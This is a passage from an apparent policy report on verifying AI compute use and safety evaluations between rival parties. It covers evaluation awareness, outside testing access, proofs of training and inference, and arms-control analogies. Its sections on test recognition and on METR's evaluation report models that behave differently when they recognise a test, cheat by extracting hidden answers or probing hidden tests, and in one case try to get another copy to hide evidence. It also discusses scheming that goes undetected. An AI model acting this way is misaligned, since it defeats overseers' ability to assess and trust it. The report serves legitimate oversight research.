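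The targets include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10 per cent and detecting any unauthorised move of the chips. With a 10 per cent error, the example host's 8.64 × 10²⁵ operations could look like 9.5 × 10²⁵ at most, which is still under the limit, but a host that had used 9.5 × 10²⁵ could appear to be over it. Lucid has published no results. It acknowledges that nobody knows how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the system gives no information about chips without the equipment.

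The choice of attacker is the part of the project that matters most to a rival. The institute does not compete with Lucid, but its job is to break the system, so its failure would be stronger evidence of security than a successful demonstration by Lucid. A foreign government might still want to send its own attackers. According to Lucid, a progress report by Amodo found that hostile testing of re-running had not started, and that physical security and the secure servers needed for re-running were behind schedule.

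Finding a cluster that two rivals both trust may be the hardest part. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that doesn't need mutually trusted AI chips. Fast chips would re-run the work in isolation, while small, simple devices would compute the hashes, compare results and control what information could leave. Each side would then have to secure only the small devices, which is far easier than vetting a modern AI chip.

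| Method | What the verifier must be allowed to see | Could a rival rely on the result? | How ready is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and supply records | Factory output, sales and serial numbers | Yes, for chips that it or its allies make; otherwise it needs observers in the factories | About a year to set up, but millions of older chips are hard to trace |
| Satellites, electricity and customs data | Nothing, unless the host shares its records | Yes, as grounds for suspicion, though others may doubt secret evidence | Available now; weak against small or well-hidden sites |
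| Counting chips on site | Buildings, racks and serial numbers | Yes, if it chooses which chips to check and takes part in the visit | Available now, given access |
| Logs kept by chips | Selected chips and the hashes they recorded | Only if it trusts the chip's design and can detect tampering | Needs new software and probably new chips |
| Compute accounting | Chip counts, work records and power readings | Partly; power readings alone leave a wide margin | The arithmetic is simple, but estimates of utilisation need work |
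| Telling training from inference by power | The current to each chip, or the power supply of the building | Perhaps, if it owns the sensor and supervises the set-up | Works on single chips in the laboratory; only simulations for whole data centres |
| Limits on network traffic | Cables and switches between groups of chips | Yes, if it can inspect the cabling and keep watch on it | Needs small changes to existing equipment; no published large-scale test |
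| Re-running segments | Hashes first, then checkpoints, data and code inside a sealed cluster | Yes, for declared runs, if it trusts the cluster and helps to choose the segments | Small pilots; forged transcripts remain an open problem |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff, in private | Partly; the host may coach or threaten them | Could start soon; effectiveness unknown |

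## How can a safety evaluation be checked from outside?

A verifier that knows how many chips a host used and for how long can calculate bounds on the size of a training run, but no similar calculation shows that a model is safe. In the running example, the host also announced that its model had passed its safety tests. Before relying on that result, the regulator would want to know that the testers had the model that customers will get, that they drew out its full ability, and that the model did not behave differently because it recognised a test.

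A verifier inside the host's data centre could check whether the tested model is the one in use by comparing hashes of the two sets of weights. An outsider who can only send questions over the internet has to compare answers instead, which might reveal a completely different model but could easily miss a little extra training. Even an honest host may release something other than what the testers saw. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may change significantly in the last weeks before release. The host can also keep the same weights but connect the model to better tools, which may let it do much more.

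### Confirming, varying and adding tests

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may re-run its tests with the same prompts and scoring, examine its reasoning from the results to a release decision, or ask whether the tests measure the right thing. A test of pathogen knowledge, for example, may measure general microbiology and reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

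Re-running a test can catch scoring errors and invented numbers, but it repeats any weakness in the design. If the host gave its model one attempt at each hacking task, an honest assessor who follows the same procedure will get the same reassuring score. Assessors may also be unable to repeat a test exactly, because models' answers are partly random and the host may refuse to share a technique it considers a trade secret. The Forum says assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

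In a robustness assessment, the outsiders use their own methods. METR has its own tasks for measuring how well models work without supervision, and other assessors test safeguards adversarially. The host finds it harder to arrange a pass on tests it did not design. But if the outsiders' results differ from the host's, the audience may struggle to find out why, because the field has few agreed standards for designing these tests.

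Supplementation means bringing in specialists, such as biologists who know which steps in making a weapon are hard, to write tests that the developer lacks the knowledge to write. Their tests may uncover dangers that nobody had looked for, but the specialists are usually helping the developer's own team, so a regulator shouldn't treat their work as independent verification. A rival is most useful for robustness testing because it has the skills and a motive to look where the developer did not.

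### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a verifier gives a model 300 independent tasks and sees no dangerous failure. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes the chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the verifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails at most about 1 per cent of the time. Dividing three by the number of trials gives this upper bound approximately. If customers set the model a million similar tasks a day, a failure rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

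This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten scenarios provide much less information than 300 different scenarios. The bound also provides little reassurance about malicious users, who keep looking until they find a prompt that works rather than picking prompts at random.

If a model behaves perfectly whenever it thinks it is being tested, the trials in which it thinks so provide no evidence about how it behaves at other times. Only the remaining trials count, so a safety evaluation fails completely if the model recognises every test.

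| Trials the model recognised | Trials that still count | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 150 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 270 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 297 | 3 | 63% |
| 300 | 0 | None |

The verifier sees 300 passes in every row and so cannot tell from the score alone which row applies. If the model recognises every trial of a certain kind, running more of that kind will not help.

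### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving 12 models records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than their company's older ones.

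These scores may overstate how often a model notices a test, because Li and colleagues asked it directly. They could also understate the ability if a model hid it, and nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly. Scores also depend on how the questions are asked. A set of questions chosen to suit one model lowered another's score by up to 0.08, more than some of the differences between models.

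Models also bring up being tested when nothing prompts them to. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that the rate of this rose from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to 20.6 per cent in an experimental model. Some models searched for the program that would grade them. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during training meant to improve its models' abilities, so such reasoning can apparently grow without anyone intending it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers' models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

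The evidence on whether this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. In November 2026, however, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described a simple experiment that tempted two Anthropic models to cheat, with and without a line at the start of the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, but cheating by the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that older findings may not hold for newer models.

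Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), two OpenAI researchers compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test trials, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases.

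A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. When it correctly guessed that the test was meant to check whether it respected warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was meant to check whether it could resist malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for an attack. The study covered only six models, and the match between test and real cases was approximate. Still, it gives auditors and rivals a reason not to lower good scores by a standard amount, because a test can overstate or understate how well a model behaves in real cases.

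A verifier may have to report that it cannot reach a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model had mentioned tests too often. A regulator should be able to accept this answer without treating it as either a pass or an accusation.

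### What each level of access adds

Anyone can test a public product, including a rival that has no agreement with the host. These tests show what customers get, so they are well suited to checking whether safeguards are in force. They are a poor guide to the model's underlying abilities, because the safeguards hide those abilities and the host may limit how many questions each account can ask. They also come too late to influence the decision to release the product.

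A host can give testers earlier access and a version of the model without safeguards, so that they can estimate what it could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights. The testers still need some assurance that this version is as capable as the product, perhaps from comparing the two on harmless tasks. They also learn only about the questions they thought to ask. Charnock and colleagues warn that this kind of testing has been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

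Some hosts might give testers more access without handing over the weights. Testers who can train the model on their own examples may bring out abilities that prompts alone miss. Testers who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word can calculate how often it would give a rare answer, provided they know which words to look for. Without those probabilities, they would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a dangerous answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts.

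Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The raw text can help testers tell a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or deliberately does badly, and it shows whether the model mentioned a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited this reasoning in OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Someone who had only the original 13.2 per cent figure would not have known that the rate nearly doubled without the remarks.

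A model may notice that it is being tested without writing this down. Testers who have the weights can look for signs of this in the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview and found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for written awareness. Anthropic has also reported a rate of 16 per cent using another method of reading activations. The 6.5 and 16 per cent figures depend on how well the methods work, so neither is a firm estimate of how often models notice tests without writing it down.

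Researchers can also alter a model's activations so that it treats a test as real use. In 2025, Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to behave differently during tests, and got it to behave as it did with real users. Unlike them, a verifier examining a new model would not know in advance what difference to look for. When Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should get equivalents of any such tools the developer uses.

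Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels, each with a different amount of background information. At the lowest level, evaluators can question the model and see its answers but get minimal background information, which might be enough for a minor update. The middle level adds partial access to the model's internals. The highest gives full access, along with detailed records of the training data and the developer's own tests. A rival can usually examine a model's internals only if the developer has published the weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. Western institutes can therefore examine some Chinese models more closely than most independent evaluators can examine leading American ones, although published weights don't show how the developer ran its own tests.

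### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI had given METR online access to the final checkpoint, to a version without safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to the software that lets the model carry out programming tasks, and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did not list access to activations or earlier checkpoints.

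METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its early submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts.

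| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model the same credit for finding the answer as for doing the work. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

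METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the most serious level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A regulator should therefore give the conclusion less weight than a measurement METR made entirely by itself.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and trying to conceal things, and had told METR about it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. In one incident OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR also said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

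OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's text before publication. METR said the two organizations informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and that METR had not changed any conclusion as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Even readers who fully trust METR can't be sure that a more damaging report would have been published.

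### Testing before training ends

METR thought that a traditional test before release could not show whether a model was merely getting better at evading monitoring. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) similarly argues for examining training itself. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers do not want and hides its intentions or abilities from them.

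Apollo Research argues that a test of the final checkpoint will miss a scheming model if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to predict what it would do in other circumstances. An earlier checkpoint might not meet both conditions. Suppose that halfway through training, 3 per cent of a model's written reasoning mentions deceiving its graders, and the figure falls to zero after the developer adds examples of more acceptable reasoning. The extra training might have removed the tendency to deceive or only stopped the model from writing about it. Someone who sees only the final model would not know about the earlier reasoning, so they would have no reason to check which had happened.

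Apollo Research proposes three ways to look further back:

- In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test checkpoints from different stages of training. The developer could run a fixed set of tests for them, or let them question the models directly and follow up on anything odd.
- In data inspections, they examine the training examples, tasks and rewards. These could show whether training had actually rewarded the model for scheming.
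- In process reviews, they read a record of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. In the example above, the record would show when it added the new examples and why.

Developers already investigate problems during training, but Apollo Research thinks they have little commercial reason to search for scheming that does not affect the product. It also expects outside assessments to cause few delays, because they can take place while training continues. The main obstacle is that these assessments would expose some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Early trials could use an old training run, or only the data from between two similar checkpoints that behave very differently.

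The case for assessing models during training is far from proven. Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming would be much easier to detect then, and accepts that it might be undetectable throughout training. Nobody has seen a scheming model emerge naturally, so nobody knows exactly what to look for. Apollo Research also plans to carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in persuading developers. The more modest claim that a final test cannot reveal what the developer trained away seems hard to dispute.

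A test of the final checkpoint can also come too early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access while it wrote new tests. UK AISI has suggested repeating tests whenever a model gains important features or outside research makes it easier to draw out new abilities.

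### Weak tests and alarming ones

A host that wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities can get one through choices that seem defensible, such as giving the model few attempts, basic tools or little time. Charnock and colleagues also mention developers that published results only with safeguards on, which can understate how dangerous a system would be if someone got around them. Tight deadlines can also weaken an outsider's test. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

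A rival has an incentive to make the host's model look dangerous, while the host has an incentive to make it look safe. Suppose the model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. The host gives it one attempt per trial and reports that it usually fails. The rival gives it 50 attempts per trial and finds that it succeeds at least once in about 92 per cent of trials (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Both results are correct, but the rival's is more relevant if a criminal can recognise a success and easily try again, and the host's is more relevant if the criminal gets only one chance.

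A rival that publishes only its most frightening result gains from running more trials. If a model does something alarming once in 1,000 trials on average, a rival that runs 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The rival may also write scenarios that leave the model no good option or that customers are unlikely to encounter.

These incentives reverse when a high score helps to sell the product. The host will then work hard at elicitation, while a rival gains by doing less of it. DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro looked better than CAISI's, as one would expect from their interests even if both tested in good faith.

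The two sides could limit both biases by agreeing on the test before either sees a result. They would have to fix the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing allowed for each attempt and the scoring. Each side would then run the test and publish every result, so the host could not quietly reduce its effort and the rival could not select its most frightening transcript. They would also need a rule on cheating. With such a rule, METR would have known in advance which of its three figures to use, though the figure would have been no more accurate.

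The questions should stay secret until the test so that the host can't train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that, because of this risk, evaluators need privacy too, not just developers. Each side could write half of a large pool of questions and give the other a hash of its half, so that neither could change its questions later without being detected. They could then draw a fresh random sample for each test.

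Both sides should also agree on how large a difference in results to expect from chance. If the host finds three failures in 300 trials and the rival finds nine in 300, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. If they find 30 and 90 failures in 3,000 trials each, chance is almost certainly not the explanation, and they should look for a difference in how they ran the test.

With a fixed test, nobody can follow up an unexpected clue. Apollo Research considers tests that outsiders can adapt as they go strictly more useful than a fixed set. The parties could therefore add an open round in which each has the same budget, tries whatever it likes and records every attempt. The other side would repeat any important finding on new trials. If the rival had found a one-in-a-thousand event, these trials would show how rare it was. The host's own score would rise if it had tested too gently and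 then used the rival's better method.

None of this would correct for a model that recognised the tests. The host and the rival could follow the same procedure honestly, get the same result and both be wrong about how the model behaves in real use.

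## Can a verifier check a claim without learning secrets?

A host and a rival could agree on a fair test but never run it, because it would bring the rival close to the model. The host wants to hide more than the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a proof about a commercial model should keep secret, including the number and size of its layers, the number formats it uses, the hidden instructions it receives and the reasoning it does not show to customers. Inspectors who visit a data centre could also learn how the host trains and guards its models, and the damage from revealing any of these secrets depends on who learns them.

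| Secret | An auditor learns it | A competitor learns it | A hostile state learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A careless or hacked auditor could lose the whole model | It can run the model without paying to train it | It can use the model for spying or war, without safeguards |
| Architecture and training methods | Staff may take the knowledge to their next employer | It can skip months of experiments | It can close a gap with the leading country |
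| Training data | Customers' privacy may suffer | It can copy the mixture, or sue over what is in it | It may identify people or sources |
| Security layout | A thief could steal the list of weak points from the auditor | Little lawful use | It can plan a theft or sabotage |
| Computing capacity and schedule | Little direct use | It can time its own releases | It can estimate how fast the country could expand its AI work |

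An auditor usually does harm by letting a secret leak, whereas a rival can use the secret itself. Heavy contract penalties can make an auditor careful, and a court can punish a competitor in the same country for theft, but neither gives much protection against a foreign government.

### Monitoring that deters cheating but exposes the host

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this problem is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. The monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own weapons, than keep the agreement. If the least monitoring that deters cheating is more than the monitored state can safely allow, the two states cannot make a deal.

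Leaving out the discount for time, the host will comply if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × reward ≥ *λ* × gain − cost.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt if it has not yet succeeded. The host receives the reward for keeping the agreement. It loses the reward if the other state detects the attempt. It also loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known.

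Suppose an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success and costs 4 units, the gain from success is 100 and the reward is 40. Monitoring then needs at least a 25 per cent chance of detection. If the gain is 200, the minimum rises to 87.5 per cent. Occasional visits might achieve the lower figure, but the higher one might require permanent inspectors with access to almost everything.

Negotiations between the world wars illustrate both outcomes. The great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. They could not limit aircraft without them, because a factory making civilian planes could soon make bombers. Inspections would have helped, but Britain refused them partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. It feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise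 of protection.

Iraq is a harsher example. The office that hid its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspectors who investigated that office thoroughly would have learned how to get past his guards. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections for this reason, although it had ended the programmes by 1996. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

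A large data centre, like a battleship, is big, slow to build and hard to hide. The work inside it is more like aircraft manufacturing, because the same chips serve permitted and forbidden purposes. The theory therefore suggests that governments could limit the number of data centres more easily than what they compute. Daley lists what a monitor checking the computing might learn, such as which sites do national-security work and how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. An inspector at a missile base might learn how to destroy the missiles, but an inspector with access to a model's weights could also copy them and so take the weapon itself.

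Coe and Vaynman's theory probably makes agreement look too easy when monitoring reveals no useful secrets. They find that states would then always reach a deal, since both would save the cost of an arms race. This assumes that the monitoring state can offer the monitored state a large enough reward, but a country expecting a permanent lead in AI might not believe any such offer. Their main model also leaves out false alarms, and they accept that frequent ones would make a deal harder to keep. Earlier writers, including Krass, put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy largely because the inspections that would satisfy them reveal too much.

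They see a third-party inspector as one possible solution, if both sides trust it to report cheating and resist infiltration. Daley wants agreements to depend less on that trust. He proposes a requirement he calls filterability, under which the host can check what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. He considers it unproven that this can work for frontier computing when the opponent is a state.

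### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty when governments began to consider counting individual warheads. A warhead's radiation can show that it is real, but a detailed measurement also reveals its design. An information barrier is a machine that takes the measurement, keeps the data inside and shows only a green or red light.

The host and the inspector both need reason to trust the machine. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes a check for each. In certification, the host checks that the machine will not reveal secrets. In authentication, the inspector checks that it works as designed and that the light reflects a real measurement. Authentication matters because the machine usually stays with the host between inspections, which gives the host time to tamper with it.

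Britain and Norway began working on such a barrier together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise with a mock weapon, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host. Secrecy was a legal as well as a military matter, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping Norway make a bomb.

The meaning of the light depends on what the machine checks. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a system that would confirm a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. If the host knows that the minimum is 2 kilograms and the warhead should contain 4, it can remove half and still get a green light. Comparing the whole item with a genuine warhead would catch this, but the machine would then have to handle a far more revealing measurement. A pass-or-fail test of an AI model has the same weakness if its threshold is published.

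### A warhead test that never records the design

Glaser and colleagues wanted a measurement that was safe to show the inspector in full. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

An example with marbles shows how a verifier can check a claim without learning secrets. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the totals match. He never learns how many marbles were in those buckets at the start, so the totals do not tell him how many were in the bags. If Alice had made one pair uneven to hide a difference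 between the bags, the chance that Bob left that pair uncounted would have been only one in ten.

The warhead version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) uses neutrons instead of marbles. In outline, and following the description by Glaser (2015), it goes like this:

1. The two sides start with a reference warhead that both accept as genuine and an item to test.
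2. The host secretly preloads two sets of detectors with the "negative" of the reference warhead's image, so that every detector should finish with the same total.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on which item.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each item and adds to the counts already in its detectors.
5. The inspector reads all the totals.

Suppose every detector should finish at about 1,000 counts. At one position, a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 400, so the host preloads that detector with 600. The inspector reads about 1,000 at every position and cannot tell whether the warhead added 400 counts or 40. Random variation in such counts is roughly the square root of the total, here about 32. A false item that adds 500 counts gives a reading of 1,100, and the excess of 100 is about three times the random variation.

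One such reading does not prove cheating. Each array in the 2012 simulations had 484 detectors, so even with a genuine warhead there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one detector would reach 1,100 by luck. Inspectors would look for a pattern across neighbouring detectors or measure for longer. With four times as many counts throughout, the two totals become 4,000 and 4,400, while the noise only doubles to 63, so the gap is more than six times the noise.

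The preload needs random variation too. A contribution of 400 counts varies by about 20. If the preload were exactly 600 every time, the totals would vary by 20 instead of 32, and an inspector who repeated the measurement could work out the secret 400 from that variation.

A dishonest host could preload 500 for a false item that adds 500, bringing the total back to 1,000. But the inspector might put that set of detectors on the genuine warhead, where it would read 900. The host therefore has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught in each round, and about 97 per cent over five rounds (1 − 0.5⁵).

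In simulations, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified warhead core. According to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*, Philippe and colleagues later showed that they could compare two real objects without revealing sensitive information about them. The method still relies on a genuine reference warhead, because if the reference is fake, an identical fake will pass. Inspectors might choose the reference from a deployed missile, since the host presumably wants its deployed warheads to work.

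An AI model has no obvious reference item, because each frontier model is new and the verifier wants to know what it can do. But the verifier can compare the model it tested with the model in use, and it can also catch a dishonest host in computing by choosing at random what to check.

### Testing inside sealed hardware

The nearest thing to an information barrier for AI is a trusted execution environment (also known as confidential computing), a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip holds a secret key that its owner should not be able to extract, and uses that key to sign attestations about the software it is running.

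Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this feature to run safety tests without showing the model to the auditor or the questions to the host:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and questions.
2. The sealed environment starts up, creates a fresh encryption key and signs an attestation of the software it has loaded. Both sides compare this with the version they expected.
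3. The host sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The environment runs the test and releases one overall result.
5. It signs a statement linking that result to hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a public log.

Customers can later use the model in another sealed environment, which runs only if the weights match the logged hash. This would address one of the regulator's worries in the running example, that the host might test one model and release another.

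The prototype used a model with 8 billion weights. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the sealed environment and $0.12 on a GPU. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors, and Schnabl and colleagues think a version on suitable GPUs could cost as little as five times normal use. They also had to store the weights less precisely to fit them into memory, which contributed to a fall in the score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. The environment can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The sealed GPUs available in 2025 could not work together as one environment, which ruled out models too large for one chip.

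Releasing a single score protects the weights well. A score from 0 to 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, while a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each contains 16 trillion bits. Smaller secrets, such as the total number of operations used in training, are easier to extract. If a verifier may ask whether that total is above any threshold it chooses, ten yes-or-no answers can narrow a range of zero to 10²⁶ operations to one about 10²³ wide. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions, and on how many times anyone may ask them, before they start.

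Both sides also have to read the test program, because a dishonest auditor could write one that hides a secret in the last digits of the score. A dishonest host might supply model software that interferes with the scoring. Schnabl and colleagues run the model and test in an isolated compartment to prevent such interference, but the model's answers stay inside, so an evaluator who notices something odd can't read them.

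### Neutral computing clusters

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that confidential computing is already available on recent chips but is unlikely to resist every attack a state could mount. The board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. The party being checked would bring an encrypted copy of its model, the verifier would bring its tests, and guards from both sides would ensure that only the agreed answer left the building. These data centres could also re-run segments of training.

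This protects against a thief who needs to open the machine, but it puts the host's most valuable file in a building that its rival helps guard. The cluster would be most practical for evaluations, which need far fewer chips than a large training run. Baker and colleagues say that engineers still have to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

### Proofs of inference and training

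A cryptographic proof would let the host keep its model in its own building. The host first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. When the model answers a question, the host also computes a proof that these weights produced the answer. The verifier can check the proof on its own computer without seeing the weights or trusting the host's chips, because an answer the weights didn't produce would almost certainly fail the check, whatever machine it came from.

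Such proofs used to be very slow. *DiFR* reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 986 seconds of preparation and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) needs 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove the processing of 4,096 tokens by a model with 32 billion weights. The proof costs about 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. At these rates, a host could prove the results of 300 test conversations of this length in under eight hours for about $19.

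Sable is not zero-knowledge, however, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable is well suited to models whose weights are already public, where it could show that an online service runs the published model and not a cheaper substitute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method that takes milliseconds, but each proof must include some of the weights.

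Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it has proved computations by a model that has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. By default it checks one token for each stretch of text, and it does not check random sampling, which is how most services choose words. Song puts its proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server takes to read the same text.

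Both systems prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model, because rounding makes ordinary AI arithmetic hard to prove exactly. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-weight model picks the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of cases. A host using the proof would have to offer this version to customers, or the verifier would have checked a different model from the one customers get. Song points out that an honest host running the ordinary version could sometimes be unable to produce a proof, and that this failure would reveal something about the hidden computation.

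Song's alternative leaves the ordinary model running and proves randomly chosen parts of its work, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a host could skip almost half the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would take 2,073 samples per answer instead of 315. Even in a mode that accepts a higher risk of missing cheating, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds on a GPU.

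Training is a bigger job than answering questions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a zero-knowledge proof of training in which proving a 512-token challenge took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. A frontier run processes trillions of tokens. If a proof took 50 times as much computing as the training it covered, the example host would need its 25,000 chips for 5,000 days to prove a 100-day run. Proving 60 of 10,000 segments would take 30 days on the same chips. Re-running those 60 on a trusted cluster takes about 15 days with only 1,000 chips, so for now building the cluster makes more sense.

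Like a re-run, even a perfect proof would cover only the computation the host declared, and it could not show that the test questions were any good.

### When neither side trusts the equipment

The host worries that a verification device will leak its secrets, while the verifier worries that the device will report false results. Attestation makes these worries worse if one side's companies designed the chip. As Song points out, attestation shifts trust to the manufacturer's keys, built-in software and protection against leaks. Suppose an American company tests its model on American chips and shows China the signed result. Chinese officials would have to believe that nobody in the United States had helped the company forge the signature. If a Chinese company uses the same chips, American officials may believe the signature, but the company may fear that the chip is sending its secrets abroad.

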